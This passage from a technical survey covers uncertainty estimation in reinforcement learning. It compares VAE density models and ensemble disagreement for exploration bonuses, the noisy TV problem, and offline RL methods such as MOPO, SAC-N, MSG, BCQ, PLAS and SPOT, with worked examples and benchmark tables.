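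### Why a VAE gives only an approximate count

A VAE for continuous data gives densities, which can exceed 1 and make the factor 1 − ρ′ negative. An approximation for small probabilities, which *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses, avoids this factor:

N ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1), where PG = log ρ′ − log ρ.

PG is the prediction gain. In the example of 10 visits in 1,000 steps, this formula gives a count of 10.1. The count can be computed from densities as well as probabilities, but Bellemare and colleagues left open whether it is the right notion of a count in continuous spaces.

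Using the ELBO adds another error. The ELBO equals the log density minus the encoder's error, so its increase after an update is the prediction gain plus any reduction in the encoder's error. For a state with a count of 1,000, the true prediction gain is about 0.001. If the same update also reduced the encoder's error by 0.01, the measured gain would be 0.011 and the pseudo-count would be about 90 instead of 1,000. Random draws of z can easily change the ELBO estimate by more than 0.01.

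Computing ρ′ also requires a trial gradient step for every state the agent scores. The size of the step depends on the optimiser's settings, and the step may not raise the density. VAE-based methods usually skip the trial step and use the density, the loss or part of the loss directly.

This shortcut does less harm with a fixed dataset, because the total M is the same for every pair and ranking pairs by density also ranks them by expected count. During exploration, M grows. If a state accounts for 1 per cent of all visits, its negative log probability stays at 4.6 from 1,000 steps to a million, while 1/√n falls from 0.32 to 0.01. Negative log density therefore fails Charpentier and colleagues' test, which requires epistemic uncertainty to fall with experience.

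### VAEs as a source of exploration bonuses

The best-known attempts to drive exploration with a VAE date from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. Count-based bonuses go to zero as visits accumulate, so they leave no lasting exploratory policy. To avoid this, *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) rewards a state by log p*(s) − log q(s), where p* is the distribution of states the designer wants and q is a density model of the states visited so far. The algorithm alternates between refitting q and retraining the policy. After training, it explores by picking one of the past policies at random for each episode. If p* is uniform and q is a VAE, the reward is roughly the reconstruction error plus the KL term.

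*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal et al., 2019) uses a VAE's density to choose goals for a robot. The robot collects camera images, and the VAE estimates the density of each one by importance sampling with 10 latent draws. The algorithm then resamples the images with weights proportional to the density raised to a power α between −1 and 0, retrains the VAE on the resampled images, and draws the robot's next goals from them. Suppose that a door is closed in 99 per cent of the images and open in 1 per cent, and treat each position as a single state. The door is open in half of the resampled images if α = −1, and in about 9 per cent if α = −0.5.

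When Pong and colleagues tested reweighting on a real robot, the arm occasionally opened a door after three hours of practice and succeeded almost every time after five and a half. Without reweighting, it only began to open the door after five hours. They also proved that reweighting makes the sampled states more diverse if the estimated log density correlates positively with the true one and α is close enough to 0, which is a much weaker requirement than an accurate count. Their early estimates were still so poor that they first trained the VAE without reweighting. When they turned the same density estimates into a reward bonus, following an earlier method, none of the six bonus weights they tried worked well on a simulated door.

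Klissarov, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Variational State Encoding as Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, used only the KL term, KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z)), as the bonus. It did better than a bonus based on the error of a next-state prediction model in two of three small grid mazes with sparse rewards. On simulated robots, adding the KL bonus to a standard algorithm doubled the final score on half-cheetah and improved results on hopper, but worsened them on walker2d.

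They motivate the bonus as an approximation to Bayesian surprise, the change in an agent's beliefs about its environment. But the KL term describes beliefs about one input's latent value, not about the model. It can also rank inputs wrongly. In the linear example, the KL term is 1.50 for the ordinary point (1, 1) and only 1.05 for the very unlikely point (1, −1), so the agent would get a larger bonus for the ordinary one. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that the term was highest in hallways, near doors and near the goal, and suggest that surprising states happened to be useful ones in those mazes. The good results may therefore be partly due to the mazes' layout.

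Later work used other parts of the VAE loss for the bonus. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) reports better results with the whole loss than with the KL term alone. *Multimodal Reward Shaping for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses reconstruction error, which shrinks as the VAE learns. It slows this decline with a low, decaying learning rate, so the size of the bonus depends on the learning rate as well as on the agent's experience. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the KL bonus, combined with a reward from a language model.

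### The noisy TV problem

An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing random static. Every frame is new, so the agent keeps earning the exploration bonus but learns nothing useful. This "noisy TV" problem occurs because the agent mistakes aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose that one observed number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution at every step. After n observations, a model that predicts the mean has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n, which never falls below 1. If several models each learn the mean from their own n observations, their predictions have a variance of only 1/n, so their disagreement shrinks toward zero as n grows. A perfect density model gives the number an average negative log density of 1.42, however large n becomes. For a number with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average is −3.19. If negative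 log density is used to measure novelty, the noisier number therefore scores 4.6 higher even with unlimited data, and a screen of 1,000 such pixels scores 4,600 higher than a screen of the less noisy ones.

Exact counts fail on static too, because each frame is new and so has a count of zero. They can work when the noise repeats. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which agents with count-based bonuses reliably avoided noisy TVs in grid mazes, probably because such mazes have few distinct observations.

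Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, compared prediction error with disagreement on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. They trained five models to predict the next image, each with a different initialisation and a different random sample of the data. Prediction error remained higher for the random transitions, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a simulated 3D maze, an agent rewarded for prediction error and one rewarded for disagreement did about equally well. When they added a TV whose channel the agent could change, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better.

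Neither experiment included a density model, so the prediction that a VAE would fail rests on the argument above. Klissarov and colleagues report that their VAE bonus remained effective as they made their mazes more random, while the prediction-error bonus got worse. Their result is compatible with the prediction, which concerns randomness that keeps producing new observations. A VAE trained on states doesn't predict what comes next, so a random move between two familiar rooms leaves both rooms familiar.

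### Replies to the noisy TV

Mavor-Parker and colleagues try to remove the noise without the compute an ensemble needs. They train one network to predict both the next state and the variance of its own error, then subtract that variance from the squared error to get the bonus. In their grid mazes, agents with this bonus kept exploring when a noisy TV was present, unlike agents rewarded for plain prediction error.

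Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, argue that such methods take too long to learn what is noise. Their own method rewards learning progress instead, measured as the expected log error of the previous version of a prediction model minus that of the current version. Further training doesn't improve predictions of static, so the bonus for watching it is close to zero. On the digit task, their bonus settled near zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method.

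They also tested seven bonuses on a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the average percentage of bins visited over five runs for five of the bonuses.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
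|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation (error in predicting a fixed random network) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Ensemble disagreement lost a third of its coverage with noise. In theory, disagreement about noise fades with more data, but the agent can waste many steps before it does. Some loss was unavoidable because the car stood still whenever the agent used the extra control. Of the seven methods, the ensemble had the highest coverage without noise and the second highest with it. In the noisy version, the gap between the ensemble and learning progress was small relative to the variation between runs (learning progress had a standard deviation of 14.6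 points).

None of the seven methods uses a VAE. The two methods not in the table reward the distance between observations, so the comparison covers learning progress, disagreement, prediction error and distance, but not density.

Offline methods can use the same signals as penalties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a VAE-based bonus instead of adding it. The agent would then avoid a noisy screen, no matter how many recorded transitions showed that it was harmless.

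## How ensembles measure uncertainty by disagreement

An ensemble's penalty on that noisy screen would shrink as more transitions were recorded. Disagreement is useful as a penalty only if the members agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

### What makes the members differ

The simplest recipe, a deep ensemble, gives every member the same architecture, data and training objective, and varies only the random initial weights and often the order of the data. Infinitely wide networks, for which training has an exact formula, show how these initial differences survive. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, build their analysis on this case. If f₀ is a member's prediction before training, and the recorded inputs X have targets y, its prediction after training is

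f(x) = f₀(x) + C(x)[y − f₀(X)],

where C(x) lists how much weight each recorded input has in the prediction at x. At a recorded input the initial prediction cancels out, so every member returns the target. At an input unlike any in the data the weights are close to zero, so each member keeps its own random f₀(x).

With a single recorded input, C(x) is one number, w. Suppose initial predictions have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and w also equals the correlation between initial predictions at x and at the recorded input. The members' spread at x is then √(1 − w²), which is 0 for w = 1, 0.44 for w = 0.9, 0.87 for w = 0.5 and 1 for w = 0.

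In this idealised case, disagreement doesn't depend on the targets y. Like a density, it depends only on where the recorded inputs lie, although the network determines which inputs count as close. Finite networks also learn features from the targets, so their disagreement can reflect the task.

Different initial weights do not always make ensemble members disagree. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that in linear regression with a single best solution, every member reaches that solution, so the spread of their predictions is zero everywhere.

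Training each member on a different random sample of the data also makes the members differ. (Statisticians call this bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the bootstrapped targets of Q-learning.) In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), each transition has a 50 per cent chance of entering each member's data. A state-action pair recorded once is therefore missing from the data of about half the members, and a pair recorded ten times from that of about one in a thousand. However, resampling cannot create disagreement about something absent from the whole dataset. If every recorded reward is zero, all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including for untried actions.

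Osband and colleagues therefore add a random prior function to each member, a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks, and training adjusts the first so that the sum fits the data. Near the data, the trained network offsets the fixed one. Elsewhere, training does not force it to, so the random functions keep the members' predictions different.

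Estimating a single number shows what each ingredient contributes. The number has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the members estimate it from n measurements, each with noise of variance 1. Each member computes (sum of measurements + anchor)/(n + 1), where the anchor stands for the prior function. To imitate resampling, each member adds fresh noise of variance 1 to every measurement. If each member also draws its anchor at random from the prior, the variance across members is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which equals the Bayesian posterior variance. The table gives the standard deviation across a very large ensemble.

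| What varies between members | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise added to the data | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Random anchor | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Noise and random anchor (exact posterior) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

If the members of an ensemble differ only in their training data, their predictions have zero spread when there are no data, which is when uncertainty is greatest. Varying only their anchors avoids this problem, but the ensemble becomes overconfident as data accumulate. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that resampling the data helps most when the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. In their classification experiments, deep ensembles did better than a single network, and adding prior functions and resampling improved them further.

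### How Bayesian an ensemble is

Ideally, each member would be a draw from p(θ|data), the posterior distribution over the networks' weights. Osband and colleagues proved that their method achieves this for linear models with Gaussian noise, as in the last row of the table. For neural networks, the members are only loosely related to posterior draws.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats an ensemble as an approximation to the posterior made of a few equally weighted points, each at a local optimum. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that points in several separate optima can represent the posterior better than some explicitly Bayesian methods. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023) derives ensembles and variational inference from one optimisation problem over probability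 distributions. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble performs Bayesian inference with a flexible prior fitted to the data.

These results explain why disagreement can behave like epistemic uncertainty, but they don't guarantee that the spread of five ordinary networks is the right size. Standard training doesn't ensure that networks settle in each optimum in proportion to its posterior probability. An algorithm that subtracts the spread from a reward therefore needs a weight to rescale it, which designers usually choose by trial and error.

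### Disagreement about the next state

A dynamics model predicts the next state and reward from a state-action pair. With an ensemble of N such models, an offline agent can practise on imagined transitions, but its policy may learn to exploit pairs for which the models are wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by replacing the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

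where u is an uncertainty estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues justify the penalty by starting from the error in a policy's predicted return. This error equals γ times the discounted sum, over the pairs that the policy visits in the model, of the difference in value between the predicted and the real next state. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, values never exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in size. So if u is an upper bound on the model's error (in total variation, a distance between distributions), setting λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return. They also proved that the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the discounted total of u that π would accumulate in the model. The guaranteed return is therefore high if some good policy stays where the model is accurate.

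No practical u comes with such a bound. Each member i usually outputs a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and designers have three common ways to combine them:

- **Largest predicted standard deviation**, max σᵢ, which Yu and colleagues use.
- **Largest pairwise difference**, max ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖, from *MOReL* (2020), which classifies a pair as unknown if this value exceeds a threshold.
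- **Standard deviation of the mixture**, the square root of the average σᵢ² plus the variance of the μᵢ.

When the state has several coordinates, the largest predicted standard deviation is calculated from the overall size of each σᵢ. The next table applies the three measures to five models that each predict one number. The models predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 in the first two rows, and 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, −0.5 and 2.5 in the third. In the last row, all five predict 3.0, but the true value is 1.0. Every σᵢ is 0.1 except in the second row, where the outcome is random and every σᵢ is 1.

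| Situation | Spread of the predictions | Largest predicted standard deviation | Largest pairwise difference | Mixture standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, predictable | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Familiar, random | 0.06 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.08 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.08 |
| Same wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the pairwise difference excludes aleatoric uncertainty. The mixture combines both kinds, so it gives nearly the same score to a harmless random outcome and to an unfamiliar state-action pair. The largest predicted standard deviation estimates noise. It can rise in unfamiliar regions because the networks' variance outputs also extrapolate there, but training doesn't require it to.

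Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared these measures with true prediction errors in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. For the hopping robot, the rank correlation with the squared error was 0.71 for the largest predicted standard deviation, 0.77 for the pairwise difference and 0.79 for the mixture. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the models with no penalty, picked those whose returns the models most overestimated, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. On half-cheetah, the three correlations fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. These simulators are deterministic, so mixing in aleatoric uncertainty did little harm, but it might do more in a noisy environment.

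Lu and colleagues also found that disagreement predicts error better than it detects distance from the data. The mixture standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the largest 10 per cent of errors and 0.79 for detecting the 10 per cent of pairs farthest from the recorded ones. An agent with a disagreement penalty may therefore use unrecorded pairs that its models predict well, which a density threshold would forbid. This is an advantage when the models' agreement is justified.

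Subtracting λu remains common. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that among policies given further online training, the most pessimistic did best on the original task, but the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed.

### The minimum over several Q-functions

Members of a dynamics ensemble learn from recorded next states. Members of a Q-ensemble, often called critics, estimate all future reward, and their training targets contain their own estimates. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ensembles were known to perform poorly for value functions. A year later, An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, obtained strong results with a small change to soft actor-critic. Their algorithm, SAC-N, trains N critics, all towards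 the target

r + γ min Qⱼ(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the critics. (Soft actor-critic also adds a term that rewards random actions.) The policy learns to maximise the same minimum.

Taking the minimum penalizes uncertainty. For the familiar predictions in the table, the minimum of 0.9 is only 0.1 below the mean, while for the unfamiliar ones the minimum of −0.5 is 1.5 below it. If the critics' values behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is about m − cσ. An and colleagues use an approximation that gives c as 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500. Going from ten critics to 500 therefore only roughly doubles the penalty for a given σ. When An and colleagues trained ten critics on half-cheetah, random actions received a much larger penalty than recorded ones throughout training.

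SAC-N sometimes needs hundreds of critics, which An and colleagues attributed to the critics having similar slopes. Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action a. A small step of length k in direction w changes critic j's value by about k⟨w, ∇Qⱼ⟩, where ∇Qⱼ is the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The variance after the step is about k² times the variance of the slopes in that direction. If two critics have gradients (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), a step of 0.2 along the second coordinate changes their values by 0.1 and −0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1. A step of 0.2 along the first coordinate raises both values by 0.2 and produces no disagreement, so the policy can move away from the data in that direction without penalty.

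Their second algorithm, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a penalty to the critics' loss for similarity between their gradients at recorded state-action pairs. The penalty is the cosine similarity averaged over pairs of critics, multiplied by a constant η. It reduced the number of critics required by up to 90 per cent. But because the penalty deliberately increases disagreement, the spread between critics depends partly on η and is harder to interpret as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

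### Shared and independent targets

In SAC-N, all critics learn from the same target, so they come to agree at recorded pairs even if they disagree about what follows. Suppose that, in the three-state example, five critics start with the unfamiliar values from the table (0.2, 1.8, 1.0, −0.5 and 2.5) for the untried jump, and each computes targets from its own estimates. Their values for stepping forward from state 1 become 0.81, 1.46, 0.81, 0.81 and 2.03, with a spread of 0.49. Their disagreement about the jump now affects their values at a pair that the data cover, where a density model would not indicate any uncertainty. A shared target would remove this disagreement by making all five values the same.

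Osband and colleagues train each network on its own target for this reason. Ghasemipour and colleagues apply the idea offline in Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). Each critic's target is r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the policy that all the critics share. MSG applies pessimism only when training the policy, which maximises the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, usually four or eight times.

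They also proved that a shared pessimistic target can make values too optimistic. The cause is extrapolation. A straight line through points at 0 and 1 has a value at 2 equal to twice its value at 1 minus its value at 0, so lowering the value at 0 raises the prediction at 2. Networks can give negative weights to recorded pairs in the same way.

A shared target can turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus, and it did so for at least one state-action pair in 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear models. Suppose the critics have a standard deviation of 1 at the next pair, B, and the shared target subtracts it. With γ = 0.9, the target for the recorded pair that leads to B falls by 0.9. If that recorded pair has a weight of −0.8 in the prediction at another pair, A, the value of A rises by 0.72. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 0.5 leaves a bonus of 0.22. With independent targets,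 the penalty is the standard deviation of complete value estimates, which can never be negative.

The practical evidence is mixed. On D4RL's maze tasks with a four-legged robot, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that both shared-target versions they tried failed completely, while MSG, which differs by two lines of code, succeeded. On the simpler running and hopping tasks, a shared minimum matched MSG with four critics but got worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64 critics. An and colleagues did well on the same kinds of task with a shared minimum and even larger ensembles, so sharing targets doesn't always hurt performance.

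MSG also needed a second form of pessimism on some datasets, especially those containing only expert behaviour: a term that directly lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that critics cannot predict the results of bad actions if the data contain none.

### When all the members are wrong together

The main weakness of disagreement is that it misses errors all the members share, as the last row of the table shows. All five models predict 3.0 when the true value is 1.0, so the spread is zero. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because the minimum is also 3.0. Leaving aside noise, the expected squared error of a prediction is its variance plus the square of its bias, and disagreement estimates only the variance. Members that share an architecture and a dataset can easily share a bias too.

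Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, correct for this by measuring the distance between the predictions and their target and adding it to the disagreement. They use the result to decide which stored transitions an agent should learn from again. The correction requires a target, so it cannot reveal a shared mistake about an action the agent has never tried.

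The members don't reliably disagree on unfamiliar inputs either. Lu and colleagues point to feature collapse, in which a network maps inputs that are far apart to nearby internal representations. If this happens in every member, they all represent an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one. Charpentier and colleagues note that a finite ensemble isn't guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs.

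Their experiments compared ensembles with three other estimators on balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a simulated spacecraft. The ensemble was poor at distinguishing ordinary states from random noise. An estimator that fits a density to the network's internal representation of the state did much better and was the only one whose uncertainty fell during training, as it should. This is a rare direct comparison of density with disagreement in reinforcement learning, and it favours density. But the density model was a normalizing flow, which computes exact densities, rather than a VAE. The tasks were also small, and noise is an easy unfamiliar input for a density model to detect.

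Researchers have also tested ensembles of much larger networks in language-model training, where a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining worked better than those that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Some exploits still succeeded because every member made the same mistake. Maximising a pessimistic value also pushes a policy towards shared errors, because the penalty depends on disagreement and members that make the same mistake agree.

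Shared errors may also explain why ensembles that need less compute have performed poorly in some tests. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three variants of MSG in which the ensemble members share most of their weights. The first used a single network with a separate output layer for each member. Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) passed several copies of the input through one network to get several predictions. Batch ensembles gave each member its own small set of factors to rescale shared weight matrices. All three had worked well in supervised learning. They were competitive on the running and hopping tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. The experiments don't isolate the cause, but members that share weights have fewer ways to differ.

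Later work has not removed the need for separate networks. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* describes a 2024 method as one of the few that even aim to estimate uncertainty better than deep ensembles. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

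## Keeping a learned policy close to its data with a density model

Most of the computation for an ensemble penalty goes into training separate networks. A conditional VAE adds one encoder and one decoder, and once trained on the recorded actions, it can restrain a policy in several ways. The earliest of these methods used the decoder to generate actions and did not compute a density score.

### Generating actions instead of scoring them

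Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), builds on a theorem about small deterministic environments. If the data consist of whole episodes, and the maximum in the target runs only over the actions recorded in s′, Q-learning finds a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from every recorded state. In the three-state example, this rule excludes the jump, so the values of the two forward steps become 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent correctly stops in state 1.

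With continuous states, the same state almost never occurs twice, so a list of the actions recorded in s′ would usually have one entry. BCQ replaces the list with samples from a conditional VAE:

1. Draw n latent vectors and decode each of them, together with s′, into an action.
2. Let another network shift each action by at most Φ per coordinate. This network learns to make shifts that raise Q.
3. Value every shifted action with two critics, giving more weight to the lower estimate.
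4. Use the highest resulting value in the target.

The agent also chooses each action by generating, shifting and comparing candidates. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data, and as n and Φ grow it approaches ordinary Q-learning. On simulated robots, it was the only algorithm tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four kinds of dataset. A larger Φ lowered returns on expert data and made the value estimates less stable. Slightly different settings sometimes made the values unstable on half-cheetah after 750,000 updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the VAE had begun to generate actions unlike the recorded ones.

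Because BCQ samples its candidate actions, it depends on how often each action appears in the data. If the behaviour policy took the best action 1 per cent of the time, ten samples from a perfect model would have only a 10 per cent chance of including it, and a hundred samples would have a 63 per cent chance.

*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) avoids the sampling. Its policy outputs a latent vector z, which the decoder turns into an action. Each coordinate of z is limited, usually to ±2, because the prior rarely produces larger values. Within those limits, the policy can output any z directly, including one that decodes to a rare action.

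Limiting each latent coordinate to ±2 constrains the policy less than it appears to. A standard normal number falls within that range about 95 per cent of the time, but with 12 coordinates, only about 3 in a million draws from the prior lie as far from the centre as a corner of the permitted box. The decoder gets almost no training on such vectors, so its output there may not resemble any recorded action. A limit of 2 worked well on most of the locomotion datasets that Zhou and colleagues tried, but 0.5 was best on two of them.

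PLAS scored 96.6 on half-cheetah's medium-expert data and 89.6 on walker2d's, compared with 64.7 and 57.5 for BCQ. BCQ did better on medium data, which come from a single policy, scoring 54.5 to PLAS's 32.9 for the hopping robot and 53.1 to 44.6 for walker2d. Zhou and colleagues also tested an optional layer that shifts the decoded action, as BCQ does. With the shift limited to 0.1, the walker2d score rose from 44.6 to 66.9. For the hopping robot, a limit of 0.05 helped slightly, but a limit of 0.5 cut the score to 2.1. Small shifts away from the generated actions can therefore help, but the safe limit depends on the task.

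They also used about 7,300 recorded steps to train a real robot to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. PLAS performed about as well as the expert that supplied a few of the episodes, while BCQ did no better than imitation.

### Filtering out rare pairs

BCQ and PLAS restrict only the action, so they still trust values in rarely visited states. The joint-density filter from Liu and colleagues addresses this problem. In symbols, with an estimated density p̂ and a threshold b, it is

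ζ(s, a) = 1 if p̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise.

The target becomes

r + γ max ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′),

and the final policy chooses actions by the same filtered values.

Replacing a value with 0 is pessimistic only if returns cannot be negative, which Liu and colleagues assume. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, returns can fall to −100. A value of 0 would then make an unfamiliar state-action pair look better than any familiar one, so the designer would have to shift the rewards or use a lower replacement value.

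One of their test problems is a ten-step "combination lock" with two actions. A maze with made-up numbers shows why it is difficult for a filter on p(a|s). At the entrance, the agent can stop for a reward of 1 or go in. Inside, it makes ten left-or-right choices, which lead to 1,024 exits. Every exit gives a reward of 20 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.2. The behaviour policy makes every choice by tossing a fair coin.

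In 2,048 episodes, about half enter the maze, so each exit gets one visit on average, and about ten of those visits pay 20. Every choice has a conditional probability of 0.5, so a filter that rejects actions below 0.1 would accept them all. Ignoring discounting, the agent then expects 20 from an exit that paid 20 in the data and walks to it, but the actual average reward there is 0.2. A filter that requires ten visits to a state-action pair rejects the last four choices on a typical route, which have about 8, 4, 2 and 1 visits. The estimated value of entering then drops to 0, so the agent stops at the entrance for a reward of 1.

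Liu and colleagues ran each of their two test problems 100 times with a threshold of ten visits. Their filtered algorithms found the optimal policy once the data covered it. A competing method that falls back on the behaviour policy at rarely seen state-action pairs still had trouble, because it had to estimate the behaviour policy from the same few records.

### What a density error costs

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of any comparison policy that rarely visits pairs below the threshold. The bound adds up several sources of error. The term for errors in the density estimate is

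6 C V_max ε_μ / (1 − γ)³, where C = U/b.

Here V_max is the largest possible return, and ε_μ is the total variation distance between the estimated and true data distributions. U is an upper limit on the density that any policy can give a state-action pair at any time step.

The multiplier C appears because training controls the average error over the dataset, while the learned policy may concentrate on particular pairs. At a pair that just passes the filter, the policy's density can be up to U/b times the density of the data, so an error there can count up to U/b times as much. The terms for limited dataset size and for the limited flexibility of the value and policy networks also contain C. A separate term, V_max ε_ζ/(1 − γ), accounts for the probability ε_ζ that the comparison policy visits pairs below the threshold.

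With U = 1, b = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, C is 1,000. A density error of 0.01 then adds 60,000 V_max to the bound, although no policy can fall short by more than V_max. The density term drops below V_max only if ε_μ is under about 0.00000017. The bound is therefore useless here as a numerical guarantee, but it shows how the risks scale. Halving the threshold b doubles the effect of any density error, while raising it reduces that effect but leaves fewer good policies to compare the learned policy against.

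The theorem still improves on earlier results because it requires less of the data. Earlier results assumed that the dataset covered the state-action pairs visited by every possible policy. This theorem guarantees near-optimal performance if the dataset covers the pairs visited by one optimal policy.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on a pole-balancing task, dividing the states into 10,000 bins and estimating densities by counting. They collected 10,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy that acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. The filtered algorithm was the only one in the comparison to beat both imitation and unfiltered Q-learning at every level of randomness. Each algorithm used the best of a few thresholds, and the filter's best threshold was higher when the data were less varied.

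BCQ was the algorithm that collapsed without the state filter in the hopping-robot test. The noisy data followed a procedure from the BCQ experiments, in which the behaviour policy acted at random 30 per cent of the time and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its other actions. The theorem's bound does not cover the version with the state filter, even in principle, because that version restricts states and actions with two separate VAEs instead of applying one threshold to a joint density.

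### Penalising the policy

A filter needs a yes-or-no decision about each pair. Supported Policy Optimization (SPOT), from Wu and colleagues, uses the log density as a continuous penalty on the policy. Ideally, the policy would pick the action with the highest Q among those whose log density given the state exceeds a threshold. That requires a separate constraint for every state, so Wu and colleagues constrain only the average log density over recorded states, and then turn this constraint into a penalty. The policy π maximises the average of

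Q(s, π(s))/m + λ ELBO(π(s)|s),

where m is the average size of the Q-values in the current batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by m keeps the balance between the two terms similar across tasks with different rewards.

Constraining the average log density is weaker than constraining the log density of the action in every state, because the policy can offset a very unfamiliar action in one state with common actions in others. For example, nine actions with log densities of 2 and a tenth with −18 have an average of 0, the same as ten actions at 0.

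The conditional VAE first learns from the recorded actions for 100,000 updates, after which its weights stay fixed. TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside two critics, then runs for a million updates with the penalty added to the policy's objective. The gradient of the ELBO passes through the VAE to the action, pushing the policy toward more common actions. The critics' target contains no penalty, so it depends on the policy to supply next actions that are close to the data.

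The next table gives total scores on the version of D4RL that Wu and colleagues used. Each of the first three rows covers three locomotion datasets, and the AntMaze total covers six datasets of maze tasks with a four-legged robot. The table compares SPOT with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which directly lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates them. One column shows SPOT with a Gaussian model of the actions in place of the VAE.

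| Datasets | SPOT | SPOT with a Gaussian | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | 298.2 | 262.8 | 305.8 | 287.8 |
| medium | 230.8 | 235.4 | 175.0 | 191.9 |
| medium-replay | 244.0 | 242.1 | 217.7 | 212.7 |
| Locomotion total | 773.0 | 740.3 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| AntMaze total | 359.6 | 295.8 | 218.0 | 392.4 |

SPOT had the highest locomotion total but came second to IQL in the mazes. It still beat CQL and IQL on locomotion when a simple Gaussian replaced the VAE, which means that much of its lead there came from the rest of the algorithm. The VAE made a large difference on medium-expert data and in the mazes, but almost none on medium and medium-replay data.

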